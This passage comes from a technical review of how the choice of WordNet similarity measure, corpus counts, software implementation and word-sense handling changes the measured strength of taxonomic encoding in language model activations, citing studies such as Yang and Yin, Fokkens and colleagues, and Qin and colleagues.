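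Part of the explanation is that Resnik's measure gives different scores to different pairs of synonyms. In Resnik's own data, *car* and *automobile* score 8.0 while *asylum* and *madhouse* score 15.7, although people rated the first pair as more similar. Such pairs lower the measure's agreement with human ratings, but they don't occur in an RSA matrix of distinct synsets. Among the noun pairs that people rated below 3, Resnik's measure agrees slightly better with the ratings than path length does.

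The columns for different levels of similarity matter for RSA because most pairs in a typical word list are dissimilar. Lin and Wu-Palmer have higher correlations than path length for dissimilar nouns, but path length has twice the correlation of Lin for nouns of middling similarity. The measures therefore behave differently even though their totals in the first column are nearly equal. However, each range has only about 200 to 270 pairs, and some gaps of this size will appear by chance when enough measures are compared on enough subsets.

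### Larger comparisons

The best measure also depended on the set of ratings in a broader comparison by Lastra-Díaz and García-Serrano (2015), *A novel family of IC-based similarity measures*. They tested many measures on two sets of noun ratings and three versions of WordNet. On Rubenstein and Goodenough's 65 pairs, two variants of Jiang-Conrath proposed in the paper had the highest correlations in all three versions. On the other set, a measure by Hadj Taieb and colleagues did best in all three.

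Lastra-Díaz, Goikoetxea and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility dataset for a large experimental survey on word embeddings*, published the data behind what they describe as the largest survey of its kind. It covers 19 sets of ratings, of which they classify nine as similarity and ten as relatedness, a broader category that includes pairs such as *car* and *petrol*. This division isn't settled, since they count a set of 130 verb pairs as relatedness, while Yang and Yin use it to test similarity. Lastra-Díaz and colleagues also released each method's score for each pair, so a researcher could repeat the comparison with only the pairs or the coefficient relevant to an RSA study. The survey's main result, according to its title, was that linear combinations of methods outperformed the state of the art.

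### Whether ratings identify the right measure for a taxonomy

WordNet doesn't specify how long its links are, so the lengths must come from another source. The strongest reason to use human ratings is that they are direct evidence about meaning. If people consistently rate the concepts joined by one link as more similar than those joined by another, a measure that reflects the difference describes the hierarchy better than one that treats the links as equal. On this view, the ratings only need to help choose among interpretations of WordNet, so people can disagree with parts of it.

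*Dense Embeddings Preserving the Semantic Relationships in WordNet* (2020) relies on a stronger version of this argument. It proposes a measure based on the overlap between two synsets' hypernyms, which had a higher Spearman correlation with the human ratings in SimLex-999 than path length, Leacock-Chodorow and Wu-Palmer did. The paper concludes that the new measure captures the hypernym relation in WordNet better than they do. This doesn't follow, because path length counts hypernym links, and human ratings have no bearing on whether that count is accurate. The result shows that the new measure predicts the ratings better, which could also happen if it departed from the hierarchy in the same places as people's judgements.

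People's similarity judgements often depart from the WordNet hierarchy. In the ratings that Resnik used, *furnace* and *stove* score 3.11 out of 4, although they are seven links apart in his version of WordNet. *Monk* and *slave* are only three links apart, since both are kinds of person, but score 0.55. *Journey* and *car* score 1.16, about twice as much as *monk* and *slave*, even though they have no common ancestor. This last rating probably reflects the fact that people make journeys in cars, although the instructions asked for similarity of meaning. Typicality, which the hierarchy leaves out, may matter too. A reviewer of Resnik's article suggested that people would rate *bird* and *robin* as more similar than *bird* and *crane*.

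Newer collections such as SimLex-999 reduce the influence of association, but their scale runs from synonyms at the top to antonyms at the bottom. A taxonomy tends to place antonyms fairly close together because opposites are often the same kind of thing, as *buyer* and *seller* are both persons. Yang and Yin also found that nearly a third of the noun pairs with ratings above 6 are more than two links apart in WordNet. Changing how the links are weighted cannot remove all these disagreements. The best correlation for any of the eight measures on the 666 noun pairs is 0.58, while the ratings of two groups of people can be expected to correlate at about 0.93 to 0.95. The four leading measures differ by only 0.01, so the hierarchy and the ratings must account for most of the shortfall.

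Word frequency could also make human ratings agree with the corpus-based measures for a reason unrelated to taxonomy, because those measures depend on frequency and people may judge common words differently from rare ones. The evidence for this is weak. When Yang and Yin divided the noun pairs into three groups by word frequency, the agreement between ratings and taxonomic measures didn't differ significantly between groups. But the groups had only 61, 104 and 70 pairs, and comparing agreement within each frequency range doesn't test whether frequency raises agreement across the whole list.

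Budanitsky and Hirst regard human judgements as the best standard in principle, but they also point out that people rate words, whereas the measures compare concepts. Seeing two words together can suggest senses that people would not otherwise think of, and putting a word in a sentence to fix its sense may also influence the rating. People may therefore have rated different concepts from the synsets that a researcher has chosen for an RSA study.

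Agreement with human ratings is not the right criterion for choosing a taxonomic measure. In Yang and Yin's comparison, the best predictor of those ratings was PARAGRAM+CF, a set of word vectors trained on paraphrases and then adjusted to move synonyms together and antonyms apart. It reached 0.70 on the nouns and 0.63 on the verbs, well above every taxonomic measure. But its distances combine synonymy, opposition and patterns of word use, which makes them unsuitable for testing whether a language model encodes an is-a hierarchy. A WordNet measure that gains a few hundredths by incorporating such information predicts human ratings better but doesn't necessarily describe the taxonomy better.

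Choosing the WordNet measure closest to human ratings may also make a positive result easier to obtain. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their activations are likely to reflect association and typicality as well. The chosen measure may share these influences, so its correlation with the activations could rise even if the model encodes no more of the hierarchy.

Human ratings are most useful when a study is about human judgements of similarity. The researcher can then correlate the activations with the ratings directly, without WordNet. For a claim about taxonomy, ratings can provide some evidence about how long the links should be, but so far they haven't distinguished between path length, Wu-Palmer, Lin and Jiang-Conrath. They are therefore a poor reason to abandon a measure that suits the activation distance.

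## How far do corpora, software and word senses change the values?

The values in a WordNet matrix depend on the formula and on four other choices: the version of WordNet, the source of word counts, the way of measuring depth when a concept has several hypernyms, and the sense assigned to each word. Papers often leave these choices out, so two studies that both report "Jiang-Conrath" may have used different matrices.

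### A failed replication

In *Offspring from Reproduction Problems*, Fokkens, van Erp and colleagues (2013) tried to reproduce Pedersen's published comparisons of WordNet measures. They used the same versions of WordNet and WordNet::Similarity, a Perl package that Pedersen helped to write, but got different results. Pedersen then joined them, and they compared his scores with theirs pair by pair.

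They found several causes. Pedersen had included every part of speech a word can have, while they had used only nouns. There are also two sets of human ratings for Miller and Charles's 30 pairs, from 1965 and 1991. Pedersen's program for Spearman's correlation gave tied pairs the lowest of their ranks instead of the average, which penalised measures with many ties. A bug in their second attempt had hidden the effect of parts of speech, and they doubt they could have succeeded without Pedersen's individual scores.

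They then varied these choices systematically for ten measures. The table gives the lowest and highest Spearman correlations with human ratings for the six measures discussed here, and each measure's places in the rankings. The rankings had twelve places because some measures were tested with more than one setting.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Places held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1–8 |
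| Leacock-Chodorow | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1–7 |
| Wu-Palmer | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1–6 |
| Resnik | 0.65 | 0.75 | 4–11 |
| Lin | 0.49 | 0.73 | 6–10 |
| Jiang-Conrath | 0.46 | 0.73 | 5, 7–11 |

Path length could be the best measure or the eighth best, depending on details that most papers don't report. Lin and Jiang-Conrath varied about three times as much as the measures that only count links.

Changing the version of WordNet changed a measure's rank in 223 of 252 comparisons, although the software version changed too. Changing the parts of speech did so in 208 of 504. These counts are high partly because the measures score close together, so a small change is enough to reorder them. Fokkens and colleagues note that most differences in the correlations were below 0.10. The largest, 0.44, must come from a measure that compares dictionary definitions, since none of the six in the table varied by more than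 0.27.

Their results for Kendall's tau are less reliable. They describe tau as depending on how many items have exactly the right rank, which isn't how Kendall's coefficient works. They also report a measure with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 and a tau of 0.01, but without ties a Spearman correlation of 0.83 requires a tau well above 0.2, so they probably calculated something else.

An RSA study that doesn't use human ratings avoids one of these sources of variation but not the others. With a corpus-based measure, researchers must also decide how to count words.

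### Counts from a corpus

NLTK's documentation compares dog and cat twice, once with counts from the Brown Corpus and once with counts from the Book of Genesis. It reports Jiang-Conrath as a similarity (1 divided by the distance), so the table converts it back to a distance. The Lin values follow from the other two rows.

| Measure | Brown Corpus | Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| Resnik similarity | 7.9 | 7.2 |
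| Jiang-Conrath distance | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Lin similarity | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Resnik similarity is 9 percent lower with Genesis, while Jiang-Conrath distance is more than 50 percent higher. The information content of dog and cat adds up to about 18 in both cases, but the information content of their subsumer, carnivore, changes. Jiang-Conrath subtracts twice this value from a total that is only slightly larger, so the distance between two close concepts is very sensitive to the count for their subsumer. The corpus may not be the only cause, because the two sets of counts may also treat word senses differently. Changes in the values affect a rank correlation only if they reorder the pairs, which such uneven changes could easily do.

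Pedersen found in 2010 that information content measures perform better with counts from untagged text than with counts from text in which annotators have marked the sense of each word. Fokkens and colleagues later tried to reproduce this paper, *Information content measures of semantic similarity perform better without sense-tagged text*, among others. The usual sense-tagged corpus is SemCor, a part of the Brown Corpus. Tagging by hand is slow, so tagged corpora are small, and most of WordNet's concepts occur in them rarely or never. Counts from a larger untagged corpus mix senses together but cover more concepts. Pedersen judged the measures by their agreement with human ratings, not by their accuracy about the taxonomy.

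When text isn't tagged with word senses, someone has to decide which senses of each word to count. *Dog* has seven noun senses in WordNet, including a sausage, an andiron and a contemptible man, and one verb sense. Resnik's original method counts each occurrence of *dog* in full for every noun sense, but only once in the total for nouns. Bethard, Bird and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.corpus.reader.wordnet*, divide the occurrence equally among all eight senses by default, so it adds only 7/8 to the total for nouns. Their "weight_senses_equally" option instead gives every sense a full count, so one occurrence adds 7 to that total. A user could easily misread the option's name as meaning equal shares. According to University of Minnesota Duluth's *README WN IC 30*, the ready-made count files for WordNet 3.0 have the opposite default and give each sense a full count unless the user chooses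 equal shares.

Splitting a word's count equally among its senses makes words with many senses look rarer. If we ignore mentions of particular breeds, dividing by eight adds 3 bits to the information content of dog, relative to an equally common word with one sense. Neither method reflects the fact that people talk about dogs more than andirons, because each occurrence of *dog* adds the same amount to both senses.

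Concepts that never occur in the corpus cause a different problem. The version of WordNet that Resnik used already had about 50,000 noun concepts, and a corpus of a million words can't include them all. An unseen concept has a probability of 0, so its information content is infinite. The usual remedy is to start every concept with a count of 1. But if none of the words in a list, or the concepts below them, occur in the corpus, the words all have the same information content, and Resnik, Lin and Jiang-Conrath must rank the pairs identically. The three measures could therefore appear to agree on a list of rare species only because the corpus contains none of them.

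NLTK's counting function starts each concept at 1 but doesn't pass these starting counts up the hierarchy. An unseen concept and its unseen hypernym therefore both have a count of 1, so the Jiang-Conrath distance between them is 0. The function also adds a word's count to an ancestor twice if two routes of equal length lead there from the word's synset. Woman, for example, is under both adult and female, which are both directly under person, so each occurrence of *woman* counts twice toward person. MetaCPAN's *Revision history for WordNet-Similarity* lists a 2004 fix for an over-counting problem in that package's own frequency programs.

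The Jiang-Conrath function in NLTK has two further problems. The first is that it returns a similarity of 0 for any pair that includes the root, which puts the root infinitely far from everything else. In the invented taxonomy, the formula puts the root, entity, only 3 units from car, one of the shorter distances.

The second concerns pairs of concepts at a distance of 0. NLTK can't divide by zero, so it gives them a similarity of 10³⁰⁰, as it does for any synset compared with itself. With the Brown counts, the verbs *tow* and *shlep* get this score. A researcher who converts similarities to distances by subtracting each from the highest value in the table will usually lose all the information, because 10³⁰⁰ minus any ordinary similarity rounds to 10³⁰⁰. Taking the reciprocal of each similarity recovers the original distances.

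### Counting concepts instead of words

In 2004 Seco, Veale and Hayes proposed calculating information content from WordNet alone. Their measure, known as intrinsic information content, treats a concept as more specific if it has fewer concepts below it:

IC(c) = 1 − log(h(c) + 1) / log N

Here h(c) is the number of concepts anywhere below c, and N is the number of concepts in the taxonomy. The root has an information content of 0, and a concept with nothing below it has an information content of 1. Yang and Yin describe the method as counting hypernyms, but the formula counts the concepts below c.

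The invented taxonomy has ten concepts, five of them below animal. The intrinsic information content of animal is therefore 1 − log 6/log 10, or 0.22. Dog has only poodle below it and gets 0.70, while robin, poodle and car each get 1. The Jiang-Conrath distance between robin and poodle is then 1 + 1 − 2(0.22), or 1.56, and the distance between robin and car is 2. This removes the oddity seen with the invented corpus counts, where robin was farther from poodle than from car. But animal is still slightly closer to car (1.22) than robin is to dog (1.26).

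Across the ten pairs, the two versions of Jiang-Conrath have a Spearman correlation of 0.90, the same as the correlation between the corpus version and path length. The numbers are invented, but they show that changing the source of information content can matter as much as changing the measure.

Intrinsic information content needs no corpus, no smoothing and no rule for dividing counts among senses, but it depends heavily on how finely lexicographers have divided each part of WordNet. Dog counts as a fairly general concept because WordNet lists many breeds, whether or not texts mention them. If a word list contains only concepts with nothing below them, all the words have the same information content, so Resnik, Lin and Jiang-Conrath again give the same ranking.

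When a paper names only the measure, readers may not be able to tell which version it used. Prague University of Economics and Business's *Algorithms and implementations involved in the benchmark* lists two Java libraries that both offer Lin and Jiang-Conrath. JWordnetSim uses count files from WordNet::Similarity, while JWSL uses intrinsic information content.

### Several routes to the root

Measures that only count links avoid all these problems, but they depend more on the shape of the hierarchy, and WordNet isn't a tree. Dog, for example, has routes of 13 and 8 links to the root. The shorter one, through domestic animal, puts dog 2 links from animal, while cat is 7 links away. It also brings dog closer to every bird, including robin. The lowest common subsumer of dog and robin is vertebrate, 5 links above dog, but going up to animal through domestic animal and back down to vertebrate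 takes only 4. The shortest path from dog to robin therefore goes above their lowest common subsumer, and it is one link shorter than the path from cat to robin. Nava and Wyart avoided such shortcuts by keeping only one hypernym for each synset.

Wu-Palmer uses depths directly, so a program has to choose among the routes to the root, and using different routes in the same calculation can give impossible scores. Carnivore, the subsumer of dog and cat, has a depth of 11, and cat has a depth of 13. If a program uses the shorter depth for dog, which is 8, the similarity of dog and cat is 22/(8 + 13), or 1.05, higher than the 1 that dog scores with itself. Mixed routes may explain a bug fixed in WordNet::Similarity in 2004, which had produced Wu-Palmer scores above 1. NLTK avoids the problem by finding the subsumer's depth first and then adding the number of links from there down to each concept.

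NLTK has a different problem. For Wu-Palmer, it chooses the shared ancestor with the greatest depth along its shortest route to the root as the lowest common subsumer, but then uses that ancestor's depth along its longest route in the formula. Bethard and colleagues kept this rule so that results would match an older version of NLTK, and they warn that it gives strange results for some pairs, such as chef and fireman.

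This happens because person has two hypernyms, organism and causal agent. Person is 3 links from the root through causal agent, while organism is 5 links from the root. The rule therefore treats organism as lower than person, although it is above person, and chooses it as the subsumer. For two concepts directly below person, this lowers Wu-Palmer similarity from 0.88 to 0.75. If a word list includes occupations, their similarities to one another in the matrix will be lower than the formula implies. If two ancestors tie, NLTK takes the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. Wn takes the first subsumer in its list, according to the code in Debian's *similarity.py*.

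### The root and the version of WordNet

NLTK and WordNet::Similarity calculate Wu-Palmer depth by counting nodes instead of links, so the root has a depth of 1. This raises the similarity of dog and cat from 22/26, or 0.846, to 24/28, or 0.857, the value in NLTK's documentation. MetaCPAN's *WordNet::Similarity::wup* also describes a default artificial root above the nouns as well as the verbs. If the program puts it above entity, which is already a root in recent versions of WordNet, the similarity rises to 26/30, or 0.867.

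These differences are small for dog and cat, but counting nodes breaks many of the ties among pairs that meet at the root, because it makes their similarity depend on the two concepts' depths. In the ten-pair example with imaginary activations that follow path length, counting nodes raises Wu-Palmer's Spearman correlation from 0.92 to 0.98. Each extra level above the root makes Wu-Palmer more like path length, for the same reason that a large common component in the activations makes cosine distance more like path length.

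For nouns, adding an extra root doesn't change path length, and it changes Leacock-Chodorow only through the maximum depth. The MetaCPAN documentation for Leacock-Chodorow gives that depth as about 18 for nouns and 14 for verbs, while the scores in NLTK's documentation imply 19 and 13. This difference doesn't matter if the list contains only nouns.

Verbs are harder to compare because they have many separate trees. *Hit* and *slap* belong to different trees, so no path connects them unless the software adds an artificial root. NLTK adds one by default and puts the two verbs 6 links apart. Wn doesn't add one by default, so a researcher must decide how to handle the missing values. Replacing them with a similarity of 0 can create outliers, as it did when Resnik compared nouns from separate hierarchies.

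An artificial root also makes unrelated verbs look similar, because many verb trees are shallow. Two verbs at the top of separate trees are only 2 links apart, the same as two siblings deep in the noun hierarchy. When Fokkens and colleagues included verb senses, path length gave *chord* and *smile*, which can both be verbs, a fairly high similarity. Leacock-Chodorow did not, because it divides by the maximum depth, which is smaller for verbs than for nouns. In several of their comparisons, a single pair like this caused the whole change in a measure's correlation.

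The same questions arise for nouns in older versions of WordNet. Information content also depends on the version, because NLTK matches each count to a synset by the synset's position in the WordNet data files. These positions change between versions, so a count file made for one version will assign counts to the wrong synsets, or to none, in another.

### One sense for each word

Most similarity tests compare two words by their closest pair of senses. *Dog* has seven noun senses and *car* has five, which gives 35 possible pairs. Because *dog* can also mean an andiron or a pawl (part of a ratchet), the closest pair consists of two artifacts, and the two words are rated much closer than the animal and the automobile. A word with many senses has more chances to be close to other words, whatever its usual meaning.

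The rule can let a rare meaning determine the score. When Resnik applied it, *tobacco* had a similarity of 8.26 to *horse* but only 7.63 to *alcohol*, because *horse* is also slang for heroin, and heroin and tobacco are both classed as narcotics. His measure is particularly vulnerable because it ignores everything below the subsumer, so one unusual sense in a narrow category is enough to produce a high score. Jiang-Conrath and Lin would penalise the heroin sense if the counts reflected its rarity. But with full counts from untagged text, every mention of the animal also counts towards the heroin sense, which makes it look common.

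Yang and Yin's results fit this account. They scored each noun pair by its closest pair of senses and grouped the pairs by how many senses the words had. Resnik's measure correlated with human ratings at 0.54 for words with at most two senses but at only 0.28 for words with more than four. Jiang-Conrath fell from 0.54 to 0.42, and path length from 0.60 to 0.42. They didn't find the variation statistically significant, and the groups had only about 90 to 150 pairs, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

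The closest-pair rule also complicates comparisons between measures. The closest pair of senses under path length may differ from the closest pair under Jiang-Conrath, so the two measures' values for the same words may refer to different concepts.

Using the first sense that WordNet lists avoids this, because every measure then compares the same two synsets. The first sense is often the most common one. For the verb *eat*, NLTK's documentation shows 61 tagged uses of the first sense, 13 of the second, 4 of the third and none of the other three. But when the first sense is wrong, it may place the word in a completely different branch, which affects every measure and can reduce a high Wu-Palmer, Lin or Resnik similarity to almost 0.

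The most accurate option is to choose a synset by hand and present the word to the model in a sentence that makes the sense clear, so that the activation and the synset represent the same meaning. The sentence does not change input embeddings, though. Yang and Yin describe an experiment by Resnik and Diab in which people rated 48 pairs of verbs with and without context. Path length, Resnik and Lin agreed better with the ratings made in context. Even when the sense is fixed, Jiang-Conrath and Lin use the information content of the two synsets, and counts from untagged text include uses of the words in other senses. Resnik's measure is usually less affected, because the subsumer's counts come from many words.

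### Two equivalent measures with different scores

Path length and Leacock-Chodorow should have exactly the same Spearman correlation with human ratings in Yang and Yin's comparison, because they took the closest pair of senses for both measures and fixed the maximum depth at 16 in the Leacock-Chodorow formula. The correlations match over all 666 noun pairs and all 3,000 verb pairs. But on 449 pairs of less common verbs, the correlation is 0.49 for path length and 0.47 for Leacock-Chodorow. On verbs with more than eight senses, the correlations are 0.55 and 0.53 respectively.

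Yang and Yin don't comment on these gaps. The two programs may have treated verbs in separate trees differently, with an artificial root for one measure and a score of 0 for the other. That can't be the whole explanation, since some of the noun subsets also show gaps of 0.01. The programs may also have treated synonyms differently, because Yang and Yin define path similarity as 1 divided by the distance, which is undefined when the distance is 0. The maximum depth may have varied after all, or someone may have copied a number incorrectly.

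Whatever its cause, the 0.02 gap between two equivalent measures is twice the range across path length, Wu-Palmer, Lin and Jiang-Conrath on all 666 noun pairs.

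## How much does the reported strength of taxonomic encoding change with the measure?

No published study appears to have correlated the activations of a current language model with two or more WordNet measures. The closest work compared eight measures with BERT, and switching measures probably changed the correlation by less than 0.1. Studies of newer models use one measure or none. Their scores differ by much more than 0.1, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the measure.

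Researchers run RSA on every layer of current models, but not always against WordNet. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares activations with five reference spaces, none of which comes from WordNet. They include the vectors of BERT and of fastText, an older word-embedding method.

### Eight measures compared with BERT

Yang and Yin compared their eight WordNet measures with one another and with several sets of word vectors, using the 666 noun pairs and 3,000 verb pairs from their study of human ratings.

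The measures correlate with one another at 0.80 on average for the nouns and 0.79 for the verbs, but some pairs are much closer. For the nouns, path length, Wu-Palmer and Leacock-Chodorow correlate at 0.98 on average, and Lin and Jiang-Conrath correlate at 0.97, so the other 24 pairs must average about 0.77. For the verbs, the average among the first three measures falls to 0.91, and Lin and Jiang-Conrath correlate at 0.94.

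Path length and Leacock-Chodorow should rank the pairs identically, so their correlation should be 1. If it is 1 on the nouns, Wu-Palmer's correlation with path length there is about 0.97. On the verbs, the three correlations average 0.91 with a reported standard error of 0.03, which is too small for one of them to be 1. This is another sign that Yang and Yin's programs treated the two equivalent measures differently.

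These figures give a rough idea of how much an RSA result might change with the measure. Suppose some activations have a correlation of 0.40 with path length, and are related to a second measure only to the extent that it resembles path length. Their correlation with the second measure is then 0.40 times the correlation between the two measures. That gives 0.39 for Wu-Palmer (0.97 × 0.40) and 0.31 for a measure that has a correlation of 0.77 with path length. The change could be larger, in either direction, if the activations are also related to the differences between the two measures.

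Yang and Yin's results for word vectors help check this estimate. GloVe and fastText, like word2vec, learn one vector per word from its neighbours in text. The PARAGRAM+CF vectors predicted human ratings best. The table gives the average correlation with the eight WordNet measures.

| Vectors | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, GloVe and fastText | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| PARAGRAM+CF | 0.50 | 0.36 |
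| BERT | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Yang and Yin report the average of BERT's correlations with the eight measures, with a standard error of 0.01 for both nouns and verbs. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of eight gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 across the measures. Eight values with that standard deviation typically span about 0.08, and they can't span more than 0.16 even allowing for rounding. For PARAGRAM+CF on the nouns, the standard error is 0.02, so the typical span is about 0.16.

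For BERT, switching from the least favourable of the eight measures to the most favourable might have raised the correlation on the nouns from about 0.46 to 0.54. That would matter in a close comparison between two models, but it wouldn't turn a weak result into a strong one.

BERT's averages are harder to trust. BERT needs a context for each word, and Yang and Yin used the synset's WordNet definition. Dictionary definitions usually name a broader category, so the text given to BERT often contained part of the taxonomy that the correlation was supposed to detect. The other results fit this explanation. BERT agreed better with WordNet than with the human ratings (a correlation of only 0.30 on both nouns and verbs) or the other three sets of word vectors (0.38 on the nouns).

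The choice of word senses may also have raised BERT's averages. Yang and Yin took the closest pair of senses for both BERT and the WordNet measures, which favours words with many senses. This could help explain why BERT's average is higher for verbs, which have 3.57 senses on average in WordNet, than for nouns, which have 2.79. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText have only one vector per word, so they can't benefit from this choice, and their averages are lower for verbs.

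Neither problem necessarily affects the spread across measures, which is the more useful result here. But the spread comes from pairs selected for a similarity test, including many synonyms and close relatives. An RSA word list has a much larger share of distant pairs, and Wu-Palmer, Lin and Resnik each assign tied scores to many of them, so the spread could be wider. BERT also dates from 2018, so its results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave.

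### A recent result for path length

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct recent evidence. They compared seven language models with versions of the same models further trained on images and text. Six of the seven further-trained versions were better at answering text-only questions that require a taxonomy, such as one that refers to the dog in a scene as an animal. They used RSA, among other methods, to test whether the extra training had changed how the models arrange concepts.

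Qin and colleagues transformed each model's output embedding using Park and colleagues' method and calculated the cosines between concepts. They calculated Spearman's correlation between these cosines and WordNet path similarity in each of 100 random samples of 100 concepts. The average correlation for the original models ranged from 0.39 for two Qwen models to 0.43 for Vicuna. No retrained version differed from its original by more than 0.01.

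Path length and Leacock-Chodorow would give exactly the same result, because the coefficient is Spearman's and the concepts are fixed synsets. Wu-Palmer could give a different result, and the perpendicular components that Park and colleagues found are a reason to expect cosines to follow Wu-Palmer more closely than they follow path length. If the cosines agree with path length only because both resemble Wu-Palmer, a correlation of 0.40 with path length implies one of 0.40/0.97, or 0.41, with Wu-Palmer. But 0.97, the correlation between the two measures, may be too high for this list, which varies more in depth because it includes general concepts as well as specific ones. With the correlation of 0.92 from the ten-pair example, the result for Wu-Palmer would be 0.43.

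The choice of concepts matters about as much as the choice of measure. The standard deviation across the samples was about 0.04, so two studies that each drew 100 concepts from this hierarchy would typically differ by about 0.05, even with the same model and measure.

Qin and colleagues' main conclusion is that the extra training left the taxonomy largely unchanged. This conclusion depends less on the measure than the size of the correlations does. Each model's similarities correlate with those of its retrained version at between 0.95 and 0.99. If two lists have a correlation of r with each other, their correlations with any third list can differ by at most √(2(1 − r)). This limit is 0.14 for r = 0.99 and 0.32 for r = 0.95. A limit of 0.32 is too loose to be much help by itself, but the difference would be that large only if the measure happened to match exactly what the retraining had changed.

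The method may also have built some of WordNet's structure into the vectors. Park and colleagues estimate a concept's vector from all the words below it in WordNet, so a general concept shares words with the more specific concepts below it. If Qin and colleagues used these vectors, as their description suggests, such pairs would have similar vectors even in a model without any taxonomy. The effect is probably small. If 3 percent of the pairs consist of a concept and one of its ancestors, separating them perfectly from the other pairs gives a correlation of at most 0.09, by the formula 3p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of such pairs. Shuffling the embeddings, as Park and colleagues did, would measure the effect directly.

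Qin and colleagues also tried a simpler test on the input embeddings, without the transformation. A concept's cosine with its hypernym was only 0.02 to 0.06 higher than its cosine with an unrelated category. Such a small difference is compatible with correlations of around 0.4, because it can still be consistent enough to affect the ranking.

### What other studies have compared

Most other studies that link language models to WordNet first train something, such as a probe. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a probe like Hewitt and Manning's to predict path length across 35,352 noun entries from WordNet. The probe projects each activation into 200 dimensions. On nouns held out of training, the best Spearman correlation was 0.29 for Pythia 1.4B and 0.41 for Llama 2 13B. The middle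 layers scored highest. Scores rose with model size across the Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) but levelled off at Llama 2 7B.

Orhan and colleagues used only nouns because a probe can score well on a mixed list only by telling parts of speech apart. The same problem affects one of Limisiewicz and Mareček's results. Besides the distance probe, they trained a probe to predict a word's depth in WordNet from BERT large, and its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the true depths. One version needed only 19 of the 1,024 dimensions. But the words included both nouns and verbs, and WordNet's verb trees are much shallower than its noun hierarchy. If half the words were nouns and every noun were deeper than every verb, a probe that detected only the part of speech would have a correlation of about 0.75.

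Spelling and sound can raise the score too. Orhan and colleagues also tested speech models, which reached correlations of up to 0.1. Models trained on music or environmental sounds did about as well as those trained on English speech, so they were probably responding to similar sounds. Phrases that sound alike can also be close in WordNet, as *dog* and *hunting dog* are. *Hunting dog* is only one link below *dog*, but the Jiang-Conrath distance between them could still be long. A model that simply gives similar activations to phrases with a word in common would therefore tend to match path length better than Jiang-Conrath distance.

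Other studies test taxonomic encoding without a formula for the distance between concepts. *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* uses a small neural network to predict from the activations for two concepts whether one is above the other in WordNet, at any number of links. Sakata and colleagues measured how often a linear map identified the correct parent of a concept. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether embeddings can be used to identify the lowest common subsumer of two concepts.

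The table lists the main studies of language models, with the reason each gives or implies for its choice.

| Study | Models | Compared with | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limisiewicz and Mareček | BERT large | Path length and depth, with trained probes | Extends probes for distance and depth in grammar trees | Spearman 0.82 for distance, 0.89 for depth |
| *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph* | Nine models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5 | Whether one concept is above another, with a trained network | Linear probes had failed | F1 score of 0.77 to 0.84 |
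| Yang and Yin | BERT | Eight measures, without training | To find out which factors matter | Average Spearman 0.50 for nouns, 0.60 for verbs |
| Qin and colleagues | Seven language models | Path similarity, by RSA | None stated | Spearman 0.39 to 0.43 |
| Orhan and colleagues | Pythia and Llama 2 | Path length, with trained probes | Counts links, as their probe for grammar does | Spearman up to 0.41 |
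| Sakata and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen3 | The correct parent, with trained linear maps | Separate maps allow comparison between levels | Accuracy of 0.52 to 0.93 for Llama 3.1 8B |

Every study in the table that uses a distance uses path length or an equivalent, except Yang and Yin. For the probes, the choice comes from research on grammar, where the distance between two words is the number of links between them in a sentence's tree. Nava and Wyart also start from path length, but their reason is based on how often words occur together. The precedent from grammar makes path length a sensible starting point, but it isn't evidence that the links in WordNet are equally long. Because studies have relied on path length, the literature on language models contains almost no results for Resnik, Lin or Jiang-Conrath.

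### Why the scores can't be ranked

The table's figures for BERT large (0.82) and Llama 2 13B (0.41) are both Spearman correlations between a trained probe's distances and path length, but they come from different kinds of word pairs. Limisiewicz and Mareček compared words within a sentence, while Orhan and colleagues compared nouns from all over WordNet. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that BERT large encodes the taxonomy twice as strongly.

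Words in the same sentence share a topic and a context, and a sentence has only a few nouns to put in order. Common words recur across sentences, so the probe could have memorised many of the test words. As Cao and colleagues point out, Limisiewicz and Mareček also don't explain how they handled words with several senses. In Orhan and colleagues' test, the probe has to place nouns it has never seen, many of them rare. This is a much harder task, so a lower score doesn't mean that the model has a weaker taxonomy.

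It may also help reconcile their result with the failure of linear probes in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*. That study used different concepts and words for training and testing, so its probes couldn't rely on familiar words either. A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 is enough to detect a taxonomy statistically but far too low to reconstruct its links. Both studies found that the models distinguish broad categories better than fine ones.

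The agreement between Orhan and colleagues' 0.41 for Llama 2 13B and Qin and colleagues' 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B is just as uninformative, because the two figures measure different things. The first comes from a probe trained on the activations for individual nouns. The second comes from cosines, computed without training, between transformed output embeddings for a different set of concepts.

F1 scores and accuracies are on different scales again. The F1 score depends on the share of the network's test pairs that are true hypernym pairs. That share was half in the test set, whereas nearly all pairs of concepts in WordNet are unrelated, so the study warns that reconstructing the hierarchy is harder than these scores suggest. Sakata and colleagues first removed the relations that a model got wrong in a multiple-choice test. Their accuracy therefore measures how well a linear map recovers relations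 that the model answered correctly, and it can be high even for a model with many gaps in its taxonomy.

Even with the same models and the same classifier, the scoring method can change how the models rank. *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* reconstructed a small hierarchy of 46 concepts from the classifier's predictions and counted the edits needed to turn it into WordNet's. It chose each concept's closest parent using either the classifier's confidence or the ancestors and descendants that two concepts shared. T5 needed fewer edits than GPT-2 with the first method (55 versus 57) but more with the second (58 versus 53). BERT ranked first with both methods, though it tied with XLNet when confidence was used.

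### How training a probe can hide the measure

A trained probe adjusts the model's distances to fit its target, so two WordNet measures can get similar probe scores even if the model's original distances clearly match one better than the other.

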